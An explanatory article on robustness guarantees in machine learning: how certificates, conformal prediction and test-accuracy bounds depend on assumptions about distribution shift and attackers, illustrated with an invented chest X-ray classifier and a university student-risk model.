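# Robustness guarantees in machine learning when deployment breaks their assumptions

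## What a robustness guarantee promises and under what conditions

A machine-learning model learns to make predictions from past examples, and its developers measure its error rate on other examples they set aside. In deployment, its inputs may differ from both sets. Robustness is a model's ability to keep performing acceptably when its inputs change. A robustness guarantee is a proven statement that the model's output or error rate stays within a stated limit if named assumptions hold. A robustness estimate is weaker because it only measures performance under a chosen set of changes, with no proof about any others. Both depend on assumptions about data that the developers have not yet seen and mostly do not control.

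A model can perform much worse in use than in testing. Siberian Federal University runs a service called Pythia, which predicts which students will fail at least one course in the current semester so that staff can intervene early. Kustitskaya, Esin and Noskov (2025), in *Model Drift in Deployed Machine Learning Models for Predicting Learning Success*, followed Pythia's models over three academic years. One model relies mainly on students' activity on the university's e-learning platform, such as clicks, submitted assignments and grades so far. Its recall (the share of at-risk students it flags) was 0.991 for autumn 2022, 0.58 for autumn 2023 and 0.689 for autumn 2024.

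The 0.991 came from five-fold cross-validation, in which the developers split the data into five parts and tested a model on each part after training it on the other four. Every test case therefore came from the same year as the training cases, so the figure did not measure performance in use. Kustitskaya and colleagues conclude from the gap that the model had overfitted, meaning it had learned peculiarities of the 2022 data that did not recur, and they add that changes in the data may have contributed.

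Their measurements give evidence both for and against overfitting. Recall collapsed between autumn 2022 and autumn 2023, although the input features, taken one at a time over all students, barely changed. By autumn 2024 half of the features had drifted noticeably, yet recall was better. This looks like overfitting. However, a separate classifier could identify a record's year almost without error, so the features had shifted in combination, and retraining with more cautious settings brought no noticeable improvement by itself. The test may also have been too easy, though this is only a guess. The platform data are weekly, so one student supplies many similar rows with the same outcome, and a random split would put that student in both the training and the test sets.

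### A hospital and its X-ray classifier

A simpler case, with invented numbers, makes the arithmetic easier to follow. A hospital buys a classifier that reads chest X-rays. The company that developed it and supplies it under its own name is the provider; the hospital, which uses it in its own work, is the deployer. Most scans are routine ones, for which the patient comes to the radiology department. Others come from a portable scanner, which staff wheel to the bedside of patients too ill to leave it. The classifier errs on 2% of routine scans and on 20% of portable ones. In the provider's test data 5% of the scans were portable, so the error rate on the test was

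$$0.95 \times 2\% + 0.05 \times 20\% = 1.9\% + 1.0\% = 2.9\%.$$

Portable scans made up a twentieth of the test and produced about a third of the errors. The 2.9% depends on the classifier's two error rates, 2% and 20%, and on the 5% share of portable scans in the test set. The hospital's own mix of scans may be different or may change later.

Similar problems have arisen with real medical models. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, describe a pneumonia classifier that owed its test performance partly to incidental features of the X-rays, such as hooks at the edges of the images. Another model matched certified ophthalmologists at diagnosing diabetic eye disease, but in Thai clinics it could not grade many of the images because staff had taken them in poor light. A buyer could foresee some of these problems from a description of the data. *What Can Artificial Intelligence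 Learn from Medicine?* (2026) recommends providing such information so that the training data can be compared with the place of use. In the example, the provider knows the composition of the test data and the hospital knows its own scans, so the comparison needs information from both.

### What must stay stable, under which changes, within what tolerance

"Robust" sounds like a property that a model has or lacks, as a chair is sturdy or not. Freiesleben and Grote argue that it is a relation. There is a target $T$ that must stay stable, a modifier $M$ that changes, a domain $D$ of changes under consideration, and a tolerance $\alpha$. The target is robust if

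$$d(T,\; T \mid do(M=m)) \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } m \in D,$$

where $do(M=m)$ means that someone sets the modifier to the value $m$, and $d$ measures how far the target moves as a result. The modifier and its domain together answer one question (under which changes?), so a complete claim has three parts. For the X-ray classifier it might read: the error rate stays within one percentage point of its tested value when the brightness of the images varies by up to 10%.

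A robustness guarantee becomes a different claim if its target, the changes it covers or its tolerance is altered. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, show this for the target, which they call the "robustness of what". A filter that picks out videos safe for children should keep its precision, because letting one harmful video through is worse than holding back several good ones. A shop using a system to detect shoplifters may care more about recall and accept false alarms. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, note that fog and heavy rain matter a great deal to a driverless train and hardly at all to a vehicle inside a factory. They consider it generally impractical to measure a system's overall robustness, but feasible to measure its robustness against specific, well-defined conditions. The tolerance depends on how serious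 an error would be. Freiesleben and Grote would allow the target to vary much less for a tool for clinical decisions than for a filter for emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

The definition requires only stability, so a model can meet it and still be useless. A classifier that answers "no finding" for every scan is perfectly robust if robustness means that its answer stays the same. *Machine Learning Robustness* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2024) therefore treats good performance on unchanged data as necessary for robustness but not sufficient.

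International standards have tended to define robustness much more broadly. According to Tamponi and colleagues, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, a technical report on neural networks from the two main international standards bodies, describes it as the ability to maintain a level of performance "under any circumstances". ISO/IEC 25059, a quality standard for AI systems, uses the same phrase, as quoted by arc42, a website on software quality. A definition that must serve every kind of AI system cannot list the fog, scanners and typing errors that matter to each, but nobody can test a claim this broad. Read literally, it is also false of any useful classifier, which would have to be right even about a blank image. Freiesleben and Grote make a related logical point that if no change to the modifier ever changes the target, the modifier does not cause the target, and robustness to it is trivial.

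Other definitions include only some of the three parts. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) refers to "a variety of circumstances", and *Why Improving AI Reliability Metrics May Not Lead to Reliability*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, asks which circumstances are relevant. A draft of a later part of the ISO/IEC 24029 series defines the related term "stability" as invariant output "under specified perturbations on input". In principle, this names the changes, but "invariant" allows no tolerance. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) includes all three parts, since its test of robustness is whether predictive performance stays within an acceptable tolerance under specified changes to the input.

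### Robustness and reliability

Heim, Wright and Shriver (2025), in *A Guide to Failure in Machine Learning*, attribute model failures to two causes, lack of reliability and lack of robustness. The NIST definitions that CSET quotes suggest how to distinguish them. Reliability means performing as required, without failure, for a given time and "under given conditions", whereas robustness concerns performance as the conditions vary. So a model is unreliable if it errs too often on the kind of cases its developers built and tested it for, and it lacks robustness if its performance falls too far when the cases change.

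The student-risk model shows why the distinction between reliability and robustness is useful but can be hard to apply. If the model had overfitted, it would also have done badly on new students from 2022, which makes this a reliability failure. If students' behaviour or the e-learning courses had changed, it was a robustness failure. The recall of 0.58 could result from either cause or both.

Someone who sets a limit on a system's total failures may want to count both kinds together. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) proposes to write the tolerable error as a sum,

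$$R(f) = R^{(r)}(f) + R^{(g)}(f),$$

in which $R^{(r)}$ is the share allotted to failures of robustness and $R^{(g)}$ is the remainder. This is a suggestion for future work rather than a tested method, and dividing observed failures between the two terms would run into the same difficulty as the student case. It does at least stop a supplier from meeting the limit by leaving one kind of failure out of the count.

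### The form of a guarantee: if A, then at most e

A robustness guarantee has the logical form

$$A \;\Rightarrow\; \text{error} \le e,$$

where $A$ stands for the assumptions and $e$ for the limit. The proof establishes the arrow. Whether $A$ holds in a given hospital is a separate, empirical question, and no amount of checking the proof will answer it.

The theorem only covers cases where $A$ holds, so if $A$ fails, the theorem is still true but implies nothing about the system. The error may be far above $e$, or it may still be below $e$, either by luck or because $A$ was stricter than necessary. To find out, someone has to measure the error or prove a different theorem from weaker assumptions.

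A measured estimate, such as "The classifier erred on 2.9% of the test scans", is a fact about the past and stays true whatever happens later. But readers use it to predict that the classifier will err on about 2.9% of the hospital's scans, and that prediction can be wrong. It also rests on an assumption, which is that test data and future data come from the same distribution, so that each kind of case is equally probable in both. *Robustness quantification* (2025) notes that people who assess classifiers often make this assumption tacitly. A guarantee has the advantage that its assumptions are written down, so a buyer can look them up.

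The claims that providers make fall into three families, and only two of them are guarantees in the strict sense.

- A certificate is a guarantee for one input: no change to it smaller than a stated size, the certified radius, alters the model's answer (randomized smoothing is one way to obtain such certificates).
- A statistical guarantee limits a rate over many cases, as conformal prediction does when it produces sets of possible answers that contain the true one with at least a stated probability.
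- A measured estimate reports performance on particular changed data and proves nothing beyond them.

The invented classifier comes with all three. Besides the 2.9%, the provider supplies a certificate and a prediction set, such as "pneumonia or fluid", with each answer. The sets have 90% coverage, meaning that 90% of them contain the true finding.

These results are easy to overinterpret. A certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct, so a wrong reading of a portable scan can carry a valid certificate. The 90% is an average over all scans. If 5% of scans are portable, the sets could miss the true finding on every one of those and still reach 90% by containing it on just under 95% of the routine scans. One measured estimate that Ben Braiek and Khomh describe divides accuracy on changed data by accuracy on the original data, so a score near 1 means little loss. Comparing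 portable scans with routine ones gives 0.80 / 0.98, or about 0.82. That figure can't be used to predict how the classifier would do with a new make of scanner.

### Describing the changes

All these claims assume limits on how the data may change. Stating those limits requires terms for the kinds of change, and the terms required differ between guarantees.

A distribution shift is a difference between the data on which someone tested a model and the data it meets in use. Write $X$ for the input (the scan) and $Y$ for the correct answer, or label (the true finding). The joint probability of the two factors as

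$$P(X, Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X),$$

and Kustitskaya and colleagues use this to separate three kinds of shift. In covariate shift the inputs $P(X)$ change, as when more scans come from the portable machine. In label shift the frequencies $P(Y)$ change, as when pneumonia becomes more common in winter. In concept shift the relation $P(Y \mid X)$ changes: if radiologists adopt a stricter definition of pneumonia, the same image now has a different correct answer.

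Concept shift does the most direct damage because the relation the model learned no longer holds. Kustitskaya and colleagues point out that covariate shift can be harmless, since the correct boundary between classes may not move. But it harms the X-ray classifier even if the relation between image and disease stays fixed. The classifier is less accurate on one kind of image and now sees more of that kind, so its average error rises.

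The three kinds also overlap. Suppose that a certain shadow appears on 80% of scans with pneumonia and on 10% of the others. If 10% of patients have pneumonia, a scan with the shadow indicates it with probability 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or about 47%. If pneumonia doubles to 20% and the shadow is as common in each group as before, the probability is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08), or about 67%. Only the label frequencies changed at the source, but this changed $P(Y \mid X)$ too. Authors also do not always use the names in the same way. Freiesleben and Grote illustrate label shift with later variants of COVID-19 in which a dry cough and loss of smell were less typical, but under the definitions above that is a change in the relation between symptoms and disease. It is safer to ask which probabilities someone assumes are fixed than to rely on the name of the shift.

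Certificates do not involve distributions at all. They concern one image and the changes to it, and to speak of a small change one needs a norm, a rule for measuring its size. If $\delta_i$ is the change in pixel $i$, two common choices are

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} \quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|,$$

the total change (l2) and the largest change to any single pixel (l-infinity). They can disagree completely about which of two changes is larger. Take an image of a million pixels with brightness from 0 to 1. Brightening every pixel by 0.01 has size 10 in the l2 norm and 0.01 in the l-infinity norm. Altering a single pixel by 0.5 has size 0.5 in both. A certificate with an l2 radius of 1 therefore covers the altered pixel and not the brightening, and one with an l-infinity radius of 0.02 does the reverse, so a certified radius quoted without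 its norm means nothing. Neither would be likely to cover the step from a routine scan to a portable scan of the same patient, where the posture and the angle differ and almost every pixel with them.

When the change is deliberate, the assumptions take the form of a threat model, which states the limits on what an attacker can know and do. The hospital might assume that an attacker can alter image files on their way from the scanner, but only by a certain amount, and doesn't know how the classifier works internally. An attacker without that knowledge may still fool the classifier just by sending it queries, since Freiesleben and Grote cite work in which attacks made for one model also succeed against others. A certificate doesn't rely on the attacker's ignorance, because it covers every change within the radius, however the attacker found it. But it holds only if the attacker stays within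 the assumed limit on changes to the image. Ben Braiek and Khomh mention an attack on face recognition that adds sunglasses to a face, which is very different from slightly distorting the pixels.

Most changes in a hospital are not caused by an attacker. For these changes, engineers specify an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. It might cover adult patients, named types of scanner and a minimum image quality. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* argues that the domain should include aberrant and limiting inputs as well as normal ones, by analogy with conventional airborne software, where engineers treat a lack of robustness as a fault in the requirements. How much detail such a specification needs is still a research question, according to Schnitzer and colleagues, and a cautious answer requires an impractically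 large number of test samples.

Even a detailed list of conditions may omit how often each occurs. If the provider's specification for the X-ray classifier permits both routine and portable scans but doesn't fix the share of each, the hospital can keep every scan within the operational design domain and still break the assumption behind the 2.9%.

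## Listing the assumptions behind a guarantee

The 2.9% figure depends on an assumption about the share of portable scans that was never written down. A reader can find such assumptions by working through the calculation or proof behind a figure and noting what must be true for each step to work. The resulting lists differ a great deal between methods.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing produces certificates for an existing classifier by running it many times on noisy copies of the same input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved what is now the standard formula for the radius. A computer adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel, the original classifier $f$ answers for each noisy copy, and each answer counts as a vote. The smoothed classifier $g$ gives the answer that is most probable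 under this noise:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\varepsilon) = c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Let $p_A$ be a lower bound on the probability of the winning answer and $p_B$ an upper bound on the probability of any other answer. Then no change with an l2 size below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

alters the answer of $g$. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Suppose that $\sigma = 0.5$ and that "pneumonia" wins on a certain scan with $p_A = 0.8413$ and $p_B = 0.1587$. The two inverse values are 1 and −1, so $R = 0.25 \times 2 = 0.5$.

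The formula works because a change $\delta$ to the scan moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how much the votes can change. Cohen and colleagues found the worst classifier consistent with the votes. Its boundary is flat and perpendicular to $\delta$, so the shift takes as many votes as possible from the winning answer. When there are only two answers, the winning answer's probability under this classifier falls from $p_A$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$. For a change of size 0.5, that is $\Phi(1-1) = 0.5$, an exact tie, and any smaller change leaves "pneumonia" with a majority.

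This argument doesn't depend on the internal workings of $f$ or on the patients, so a certificate for one scan still holds if the hospital's mix of scans changes. However, the share of scans that get a useful certificate may change. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct answer at a radius of 0.5 for 49% of the test images and at a radius of 3 for 12%. These percentages, called certified accuracy, are measured estimates for ImageNet's mix of pictures. A provider who quotes one is combining a guarantee about single images with an estimate about a population, and the estimate needs its own assumptions.

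The certificate's first assumption is that the change is smaller than $R$ in the l2 norm. If all pixels of a million-pixel X-ray change equally, a radius of 0.5 allows each of them less than 0.0005 of the brightness range, about an eighth of one step on a scale of 256 greys. The norm depends on the noise used for smoothing. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) reports that Gaussian smoothing is optimal for l2 changes and performs poorly for l1 changes (l1 adds up the absolute changes to all pixels), while the reverse is true of uniform noise. An l2 radius can be converted into a radius in another norm, but the new radius is often much smaller.

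The provider must also estimate $p_A$ from a sample of votes, because it can't be computed exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winner and another 100,000 to estimate its probability. They then calculated the radius from a lower confidence bound on that probability, with at most a 0.1% chance of returning a false radius. If "pneumonia" gets 85% of the votes and $\sigma$ is 0.5, then 100,000 votes certify a radius of about 0.51, and 100 votes only about 0.28. Having fewer votes shrinks the certified radius without making it false, but the certificate becomes unsound if the provider skips the confidence bound and puts the raw 85% into the formula.

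The 0.1% applies to each scan separately, so a hospital that certifies 1,000 scans a day has to allow for up to one false radius a day on average. *LipNeXt* (2026), which presents a competing method without this uncertainty, describes even 0.1% as too high for security-critical uses. That seems strict for a hospital whose classifier is already wrong on 2.9% of scans, but the failure probability still belongs on the list of assumptions.

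The number of votes also affects what the hospital runs. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, still describe tens of thousands of noisy runs per input as typical, and propose a faster method. The hospital could instead reduce computation by certifying only the test images and using fewer votes in daily work. With 100 votes, Cohen and colleagues' procedure gave no answer for 12% of ImageNet images. They also point out that an attacker can make this happen more often with changes just inside the certified radius that bring the vote close to a tie. The certificate rules out a different answer from $g$, but it does not ensure that the system gives an answer. It also covers only $g$, so it does not apply if the hospital runs $f$ without the noise to save time.

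Two further conditions concern the implementation. The noise must have the same distribution for the original scan and the changed one. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) warns that methods that tune the noise to each input can break this condition. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) constructed a case where rounding produces a false radius.

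Finally, a certificate shows only that the answer does not change within the radius. To conclude that the answer is correct everywhere within the radius, a user must also assume that it is correct for the starting scan and that no scan within the radius truly shows a different finding.

### Interval bounds and Lipschitz bounds

Interval bound propagation gets its certificates by calculating through the network instead of sampling its answers. As Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe it, the calculation starts with the range $x_i \pm \epsilon$ for every pixel, which is an l-infinity limit. At each layer it finds the lowest and highest value that each unit could take. Where a layer multiplies its inputs by weights $W$ and adds $b$, the centre $\mu$ and half-width $r$ of the intervals become

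$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. If a unit has weights 2 and −1, and its inputs lie in $0.6 \pm 0.1$ and $0.5 \pm 0.1$, its output lies in $0.7 \pm 0.3$. If the lowest possible score for "pneumonia" in the last layer is above the highest possible score for every other finding, the answer cannot change.

This method has no failure probability, since there are no votes, but it needs access to the weights and a network made of layers whose intervals can be computed. The intervals can also be much too wide. Suppose two units always carry the same value, somewhere between 0.4 and 1.0. Their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic allows anything from −0.6 to 0.6. Intervals that are too wide can prevent the method from issuing a certificate, but any certificate it does issue is still valid. Gowal and colleagues avoided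 much of this problem by training networks to have narrow intervals. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, they reduced the verified error at $\epsilon = 8/255$ from 78.22% to 67.96%. Verified error counts every image for which the method cannot show that the answer is both correct and stable, so about two thirds of the images still lacked a useful certificate.

A Lipschitz bound limits how fast the network's scores can change. If $f_i$ is the score for finding $i$, the constant $K_i$ must satisfy

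$$|f_i(x_1) - f_i(x_2)| \le K_i \,\|x_1 - x_2\| \quad \text{for all } x_1, x_2.$$

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, certify finding $j$ at radius $\epsilon$ if its score exceeds every other score $f_i$ by more than $(K_i + K_j)\epsilon$. Suppose "pneumonia" scores 3.0, the runner-up "fluid" scores 1.8, and every $K_i$ is 1. A change of size $\epsilon$ can lower the first score by at most $\epsilon$ and raise the second by at most $\epsilon$, so the answer stays the same for any $\epsilon$ below 0.6. Since the constants depend only on the network, the provider can compute them once, and checking a scan then takes little more computation than classifying it.

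The critical assumption is that $K$ is an upper bound. Leino and colleagues obtain it by multiplying, across layers, the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a change. They compute these factors with an iterative method that approaches the true value from below, so stopping too early would make $K$ too small and the radius too large. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of the field, notes that networks built from standard layers other than attention layers have a Lipschitz constant, although its value is unknown after ordinary training. The theorem therefore does not cover an X-ray model built on a standard transformer, which relies on attention, unless its developers modify those layers. Size is less of an obstacle than it used to be, since *LipNeXt* scales the approach to models with billions of parameters. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin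 Analysis with Certification* (2026) names smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the two leading approaches for l2 changes.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) replaces a certificate with a check that needs much less computing. The check is calibrated so that the rate of false approvals stays below a chosen limit on average. This limit holds over a population of inputs and guarantees nothing about any single one. The list of assumptions therefore has to include one about where the inputs come from, as it does for conformal prediction.

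### Conformal prediction

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives the steps of split conformal prediction, which keeps the calibration data separate from the training data. For the X-ray classifier, the steps could be as follows.

1. The provider takes 999 scans with known findings that played no part in training.
2. For each scan it computes a score for how badly the true finding fits the classifier's answer, such as one minus the probability that the classifier gave to that finding.
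3. It sorts the scores from smallest to largest. For 90% coverage, the threshold is the score at position $\lceil 0.9 \times (999+1) \rceil = 900$.
4. For a new scan, the set contains every finding whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the 900th score is 0.80, the set contains every finding that the classifier gives a probability of at least 0.20. A scan with probabilities of 0.55 for pneumonia, 0.30 for fluid and 0.15 for no finding gets the set "pneumonia or fluid".

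The 90% comes from ranking the score of the new scan's true finding together with the 999 calibration scores. If the new scan is no different in kind from the calibration scans, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900, in which case the set contains the true finding. Ties can only raise this probability. Coverage doesn't depend on the quality of the classifier, though a poor one produces larger sets.

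"No different in kind" means that the 1,000 cases are exchangeable, so reordering them leaves their joint probability unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but independence isn't necessary. If someone draws 1,000 scans at random from a single archive without putting any back, each draw affects what remains, yet every ordering is equally likely. Exchangeability fails if the 999 scans date from last year and the hospital has since begun to scan many more patients at the bedside, because the new scan is then more likely than the earlier ones to be portable. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that coverage fell short when the frequencies of the diagnoses shifted, and warns that it can also fail when the images shift.

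The exchangeability assumption applies to the findings as well as the images. Suppose senior radiologists labeled the calibration scans, but the hospital checks new scans against the opinion of whichever radiologist is on duty. The two sets of findings may differ even if the images do not, and the 90% guarantee refers to findings made by the senior radiologists.

Coverage is also an average, in part over possible calibration sets. The hospital relies on a single set of 999 scans, so its long-run coverage may be a little above or below 90%, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point if the scans are independent. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that coverage in a real deployment can fall below the stated level for this kind of reason, particularly when the procedure uses its data inefficiently.

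The other average is over patients, and it can hide poor coverage of portable scans. By construction, 99 of the 999 calibration scores lie above the threshold (again without ties). Suppose that 50 of the scans are portable and that 40 of those 99 high scores belong to them. The sets then contain the true finding for 10 of the 50 portable scans, or 20%, and for 890 of the 949 routine scans, or about 94%. The argument about 1,000 equally likely positions holds for a new scan when nothing else is known about it. Once a radiologist knows that the scan is portable, its score is more likely to be near the top, and the theorem guarantees no minimum coverage for portable scans.

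*Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) tested the standard method on hospital records from the MIMIC-IV database with a target of 90% coverage. The method reached the target overall but had lower coverage in several clinically important groups. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2026) likewise warns that prediction sets can be valid on average while systematically failing on difficult cases. Those may be the cases where a doctor would want to see more than one possible answer. A provider who wants to promise 90% coverage for portable scans has to calibrate on them separately.

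### Test accuracy and the population of use

An ordinary test result becomes a guarantee if the test cases are independent and come from the population in which the hospital will use the classifier. Hoeffding's inequality then limits how far the measured error rate $\hat{e}$ can fall below the true rate $e$. For $n$ test scans and any margin $t$,

$$P(e \ge \hat{e} + t) \le \exp(-2nt^2).$$

With 10,000 scans and a margin of 1.5 percentage points, the right-hand side is about 1.1%, so the provider could say with almost 99% confidence that the error rate is below 2.9% + 1.5% = 4.4%.

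Each assumption can fail by itself. If the 10,000 scans come from 2,000 patients with five scans each, the model's results on one patient's scans tend to be right or wrong together, so the test contains less information than 10,000 independent scans would. The margin is then too narrow, though the 2.9% may still be about right. If the test scans come from a different population than the hospital's, adding more of them does not help. A test on a million scans, 5% of them portable, would give a very precise error rate for a mix that the hospital may not have.

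The statement therefore has to specify the population. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, defend this view using automated driving. California required companies to report how often their test vehicles disengaged from automated driving, and readers were tempted to rank the companies by these figures. But companies chose their own vehicles, routes and conditions, so each rate reflected both the system and where it drove. Crash counts have a similar defect, because a fleet that covers more miles has more opportunities to crash. Lin and colleagues conclude that the conditions of use are "part of the claim itself". They propose an "evaluation contract" that states the conditions, the exposure and how the data were collected before anyone makes a comparison. The proposal has not been tested empirically, but the X-ray example shows why it is needed.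 If a competitor sold an identical classifier and tested it on a set with only 1% portable scans, its error rate would be $0.99 \times 2\% + 0.01 \times 20\%$, or about 2.2%, and a buyer who compared this with the 2.9% would prefer the competitor's product even though the two are identical.

They also consider who produces the evidence, because the developer or operator usually has the most complete records but may have an interest in the result. They do not dismiss such evidence, since an outsider often could not produce it, but they want the definitions and the access to the data to be open to inspection.

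### Bounds over a chosen set of shifts

A distributionally robust bound replaces the single population with a set of them. It limits the error under the worst distribution $Q$ in a chosen set $\mathcal{U}$:

$$\sup_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \; P_Q\big(f(X) \ne Y\big) \le e.$$

For the X-ray classifier, $\mathcal{U}$ might contain every mix with up to 10% portable scans. The error rate is highest at 10%, where it is $0.9 \times 2\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 3.8\%$. The hospital's mix no longer has to match the test mix, but it must stay within $\mathcal{U}$. The error rates must also stay at 2% for other scans and 20% for portable ones. A new portable scanner with blurrier images would take the hospital outside $\mathcal{U}$ even if the share of portable scans fell.

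Certificates give a bound of this type over a very different set of distributions. In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) consider every distribution that an attacker could create by changing each input by at most $\epsilon$. They prove that accuracy on any of these is at least the verified robust accuracy on the original distribution, meaning the share of inputs for which the answer is both correct and certified. If 80% of the provider's population of scans meet that condition at radius 0.5, accuracy stays at 80% or more whatever changes the attacker makes within that radius.

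Besides limiting the attacker, the proof assumes that inputs with different true answers are at least $2\epsilon$ apart and that a change of up to $\epsilon$ never alters the true answer. Mangal and colleagues regard these conditions as mild and cite evidence that standard datasets satisfy the separation condition. For X-rays, someone would have to check whether a sick patient's scan and a healthy patient's can differ by only a faint shadow and so be less than $2\epsilon$ apart. The scans must also come from the original distribution before the attacker changes them. This set covers every attack below a certain size, but it does not include the ordinary shift from 5% to 10% portable scans, because small changes to pixels do not turn a routine scan into a portable one. Two bounds that are both called distributionally robust can therefore cover very different shifts.

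### The list for the X-ray classifier

The table lists the assumptions behind the claims in the example, including the 3.8% bound. The last two columns are included because an assumption is of little practical use if nobody can tell when it has failed.

| Claim | Assumption | How it could fail | Who can observe it | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate, radius 0.5 | The change to the scan is below 0.5 in the l2 norm | An attacker changes the file by more, or the patient needs a new scan in another posture | The hospital, if it has the original file to compare | In use, otherwise never |
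| Certificate | The radius comes from a valid confidence bound and the same noise everywhere | The provider uses raw vote shares, or tunes the noise to each scan | The provider, or an auditor with the code | Before release |
| Certificate | Rounding does not invalidate the proof | The software uses ordinary limited-precision arithmetic | The provider | Before release |
| Certificate | The hospital runs the classifier that the provider certified | An update changes the weights, or someone switches off the noise to save time | Provider and hospital | At installation and at each update |
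| Certificate, read as "the answer is right" | The answer to the starting scan is correct | The classifier misreads a portable scan | The hospital's doctors | After further tests, sometimes weeks later |
| 90% coverage | New scans are exchangeable with the 999 calibration scans | More patients need bedside scans, or pneumonia becomes more common | The provider knows the calibration scans, the hospital its own | Scan types at once, diagnoses later |
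| 90% coverage | "True finding" means the same in both places | Radiologists adopt a stricter definition of pneumonia | The hospital | When the definition changes |
| 2.9% error, with a margin | The test scans are independent | The test set has several scans of the same patient | The provider | Before release |
| 2.9% error | 5% of scans are portable | The hospital has a different mix, or its mix changes | The hospital, from its scanner records | Before purchase, then daily |
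| 3.8% bound | At most 10% of scans are portable | An epidemic fills the intensive care unit | The hospital | Daily |
| 2.9% and 3.8% | The error rates for each kind of scan stay at 2% and 20% | The hospital buys a different make of scanner | The hospital, if it confirms enough diagnoses | Weeks or months later |

The provider can check the assumptions about the proof and its implementation before the sale, and the hospital can track the mix from its scanner records. Measuring the remaining error rates requires confirmed diagnoses, which arrive late and perhaps only for some patients. The hospital may be unable to check the limit on the attacker's changes. If someone alters a file between the scanner and the classifier, the hospital may never see the original, so it can't measure the size of the change.

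### The dispute over what certificates are worth

In *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue that certificates may create a false sense of security. A certified radius is a distance from an input within which the model's answer does not change. Researchers commonly describe it as a distance within which there is no adversarial example (an input altered to cause an error). This is true only if the starting input is clean and the model's answer is correct. Researchers can know this about a test set, but a hospital doesn't know it about the next scan.

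An altered scan can therefore have its own certificate. Suppose an attacker changes a scan showing pneumonia until the classifier answers "no finding". If the classifier also gives that answer for a clear majority of the altered scan's noisy copies, smoothing certifies the wrong answer. Cullen and colleagues give the extreme example of a classifier that ignores its input and gives the same answer with probability 0.75. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and a single alternative answer, every image would have a certified radius of $0.5 \times \Phi^{-1}(0.75)$, or about 0.34, even though the classifier would be worthless. They conclude that users can reliably act only on the absence of a certificate.

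Certificates could help an attacker, because the certified radius shows how large a change must be before it can succeed. An attacker can also choose a change whose size the norm measures poorly, such as a rotation. Someone who trusts the word "guarantee" may see no need for other protection.

Mangal and colleagues start from the history of defences without proofs, in which researchers repeatedly proposed defences that withstood the known attacks and others broke them with new ones. A certificate ends this cycle for changes within the radius, since it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. They also show what a certificate can do for an input of unknown origin. Suppose the system answers only if it can certify the received scan $x$ at radius $\epsilon$, and the attacker's budget, the largest change the attacker can make, is also $\epsilon$. The original scan is then within $\epsilon$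 of $x$, and every scan within $\epsilon$ of $x$ gets the same answer, so the attack has not changed the answer.

Both this argument and that of Cullen and colleagues are correct, although they seem to contradict each other. Suppose the system requires a certified radius of 0.5. If the attacker can change a scan by at most 0.3, a certified "no finding" means that the classifier would have given the same answer for the original. If the attacker changes it by 2, the original lies outside the certified region and its answer may have been "pneumonia". Mangal and colleagues state their theorem as "x is not an adversarial example" and give the attacker's budget in the surrounding text and the proof, so a reader who copied out only the theorem would lose the assumption it depends on. Cullen and colleagues accept that the answer stays constant against an attacker within the certified limit, but object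 that it may still be wrong.

Part of the disagreement is thus over what counts as a successful attack. Mangal and colleagues count an attack as successful if it changes the answer that the original input would have received. A doctor also needs the answer to be true, and a certificate is not evidence of that. The more substantial disagreement is over whether anyone can rely on the budget.

The X-ray example supports Cullen and colleagues' general observation that current certificates are often too small to exclude changes that nobody can see. Raising every pixel of a million-pixel image by one step on a 256-grey scale produces a change with an l2 size of about 3.9. That is nearly eight times the certified radius of 0.5, yet a radiologist would be unlikely to notice it. An attacker who can alter the file at all has no obvious reason to stay within that radius.

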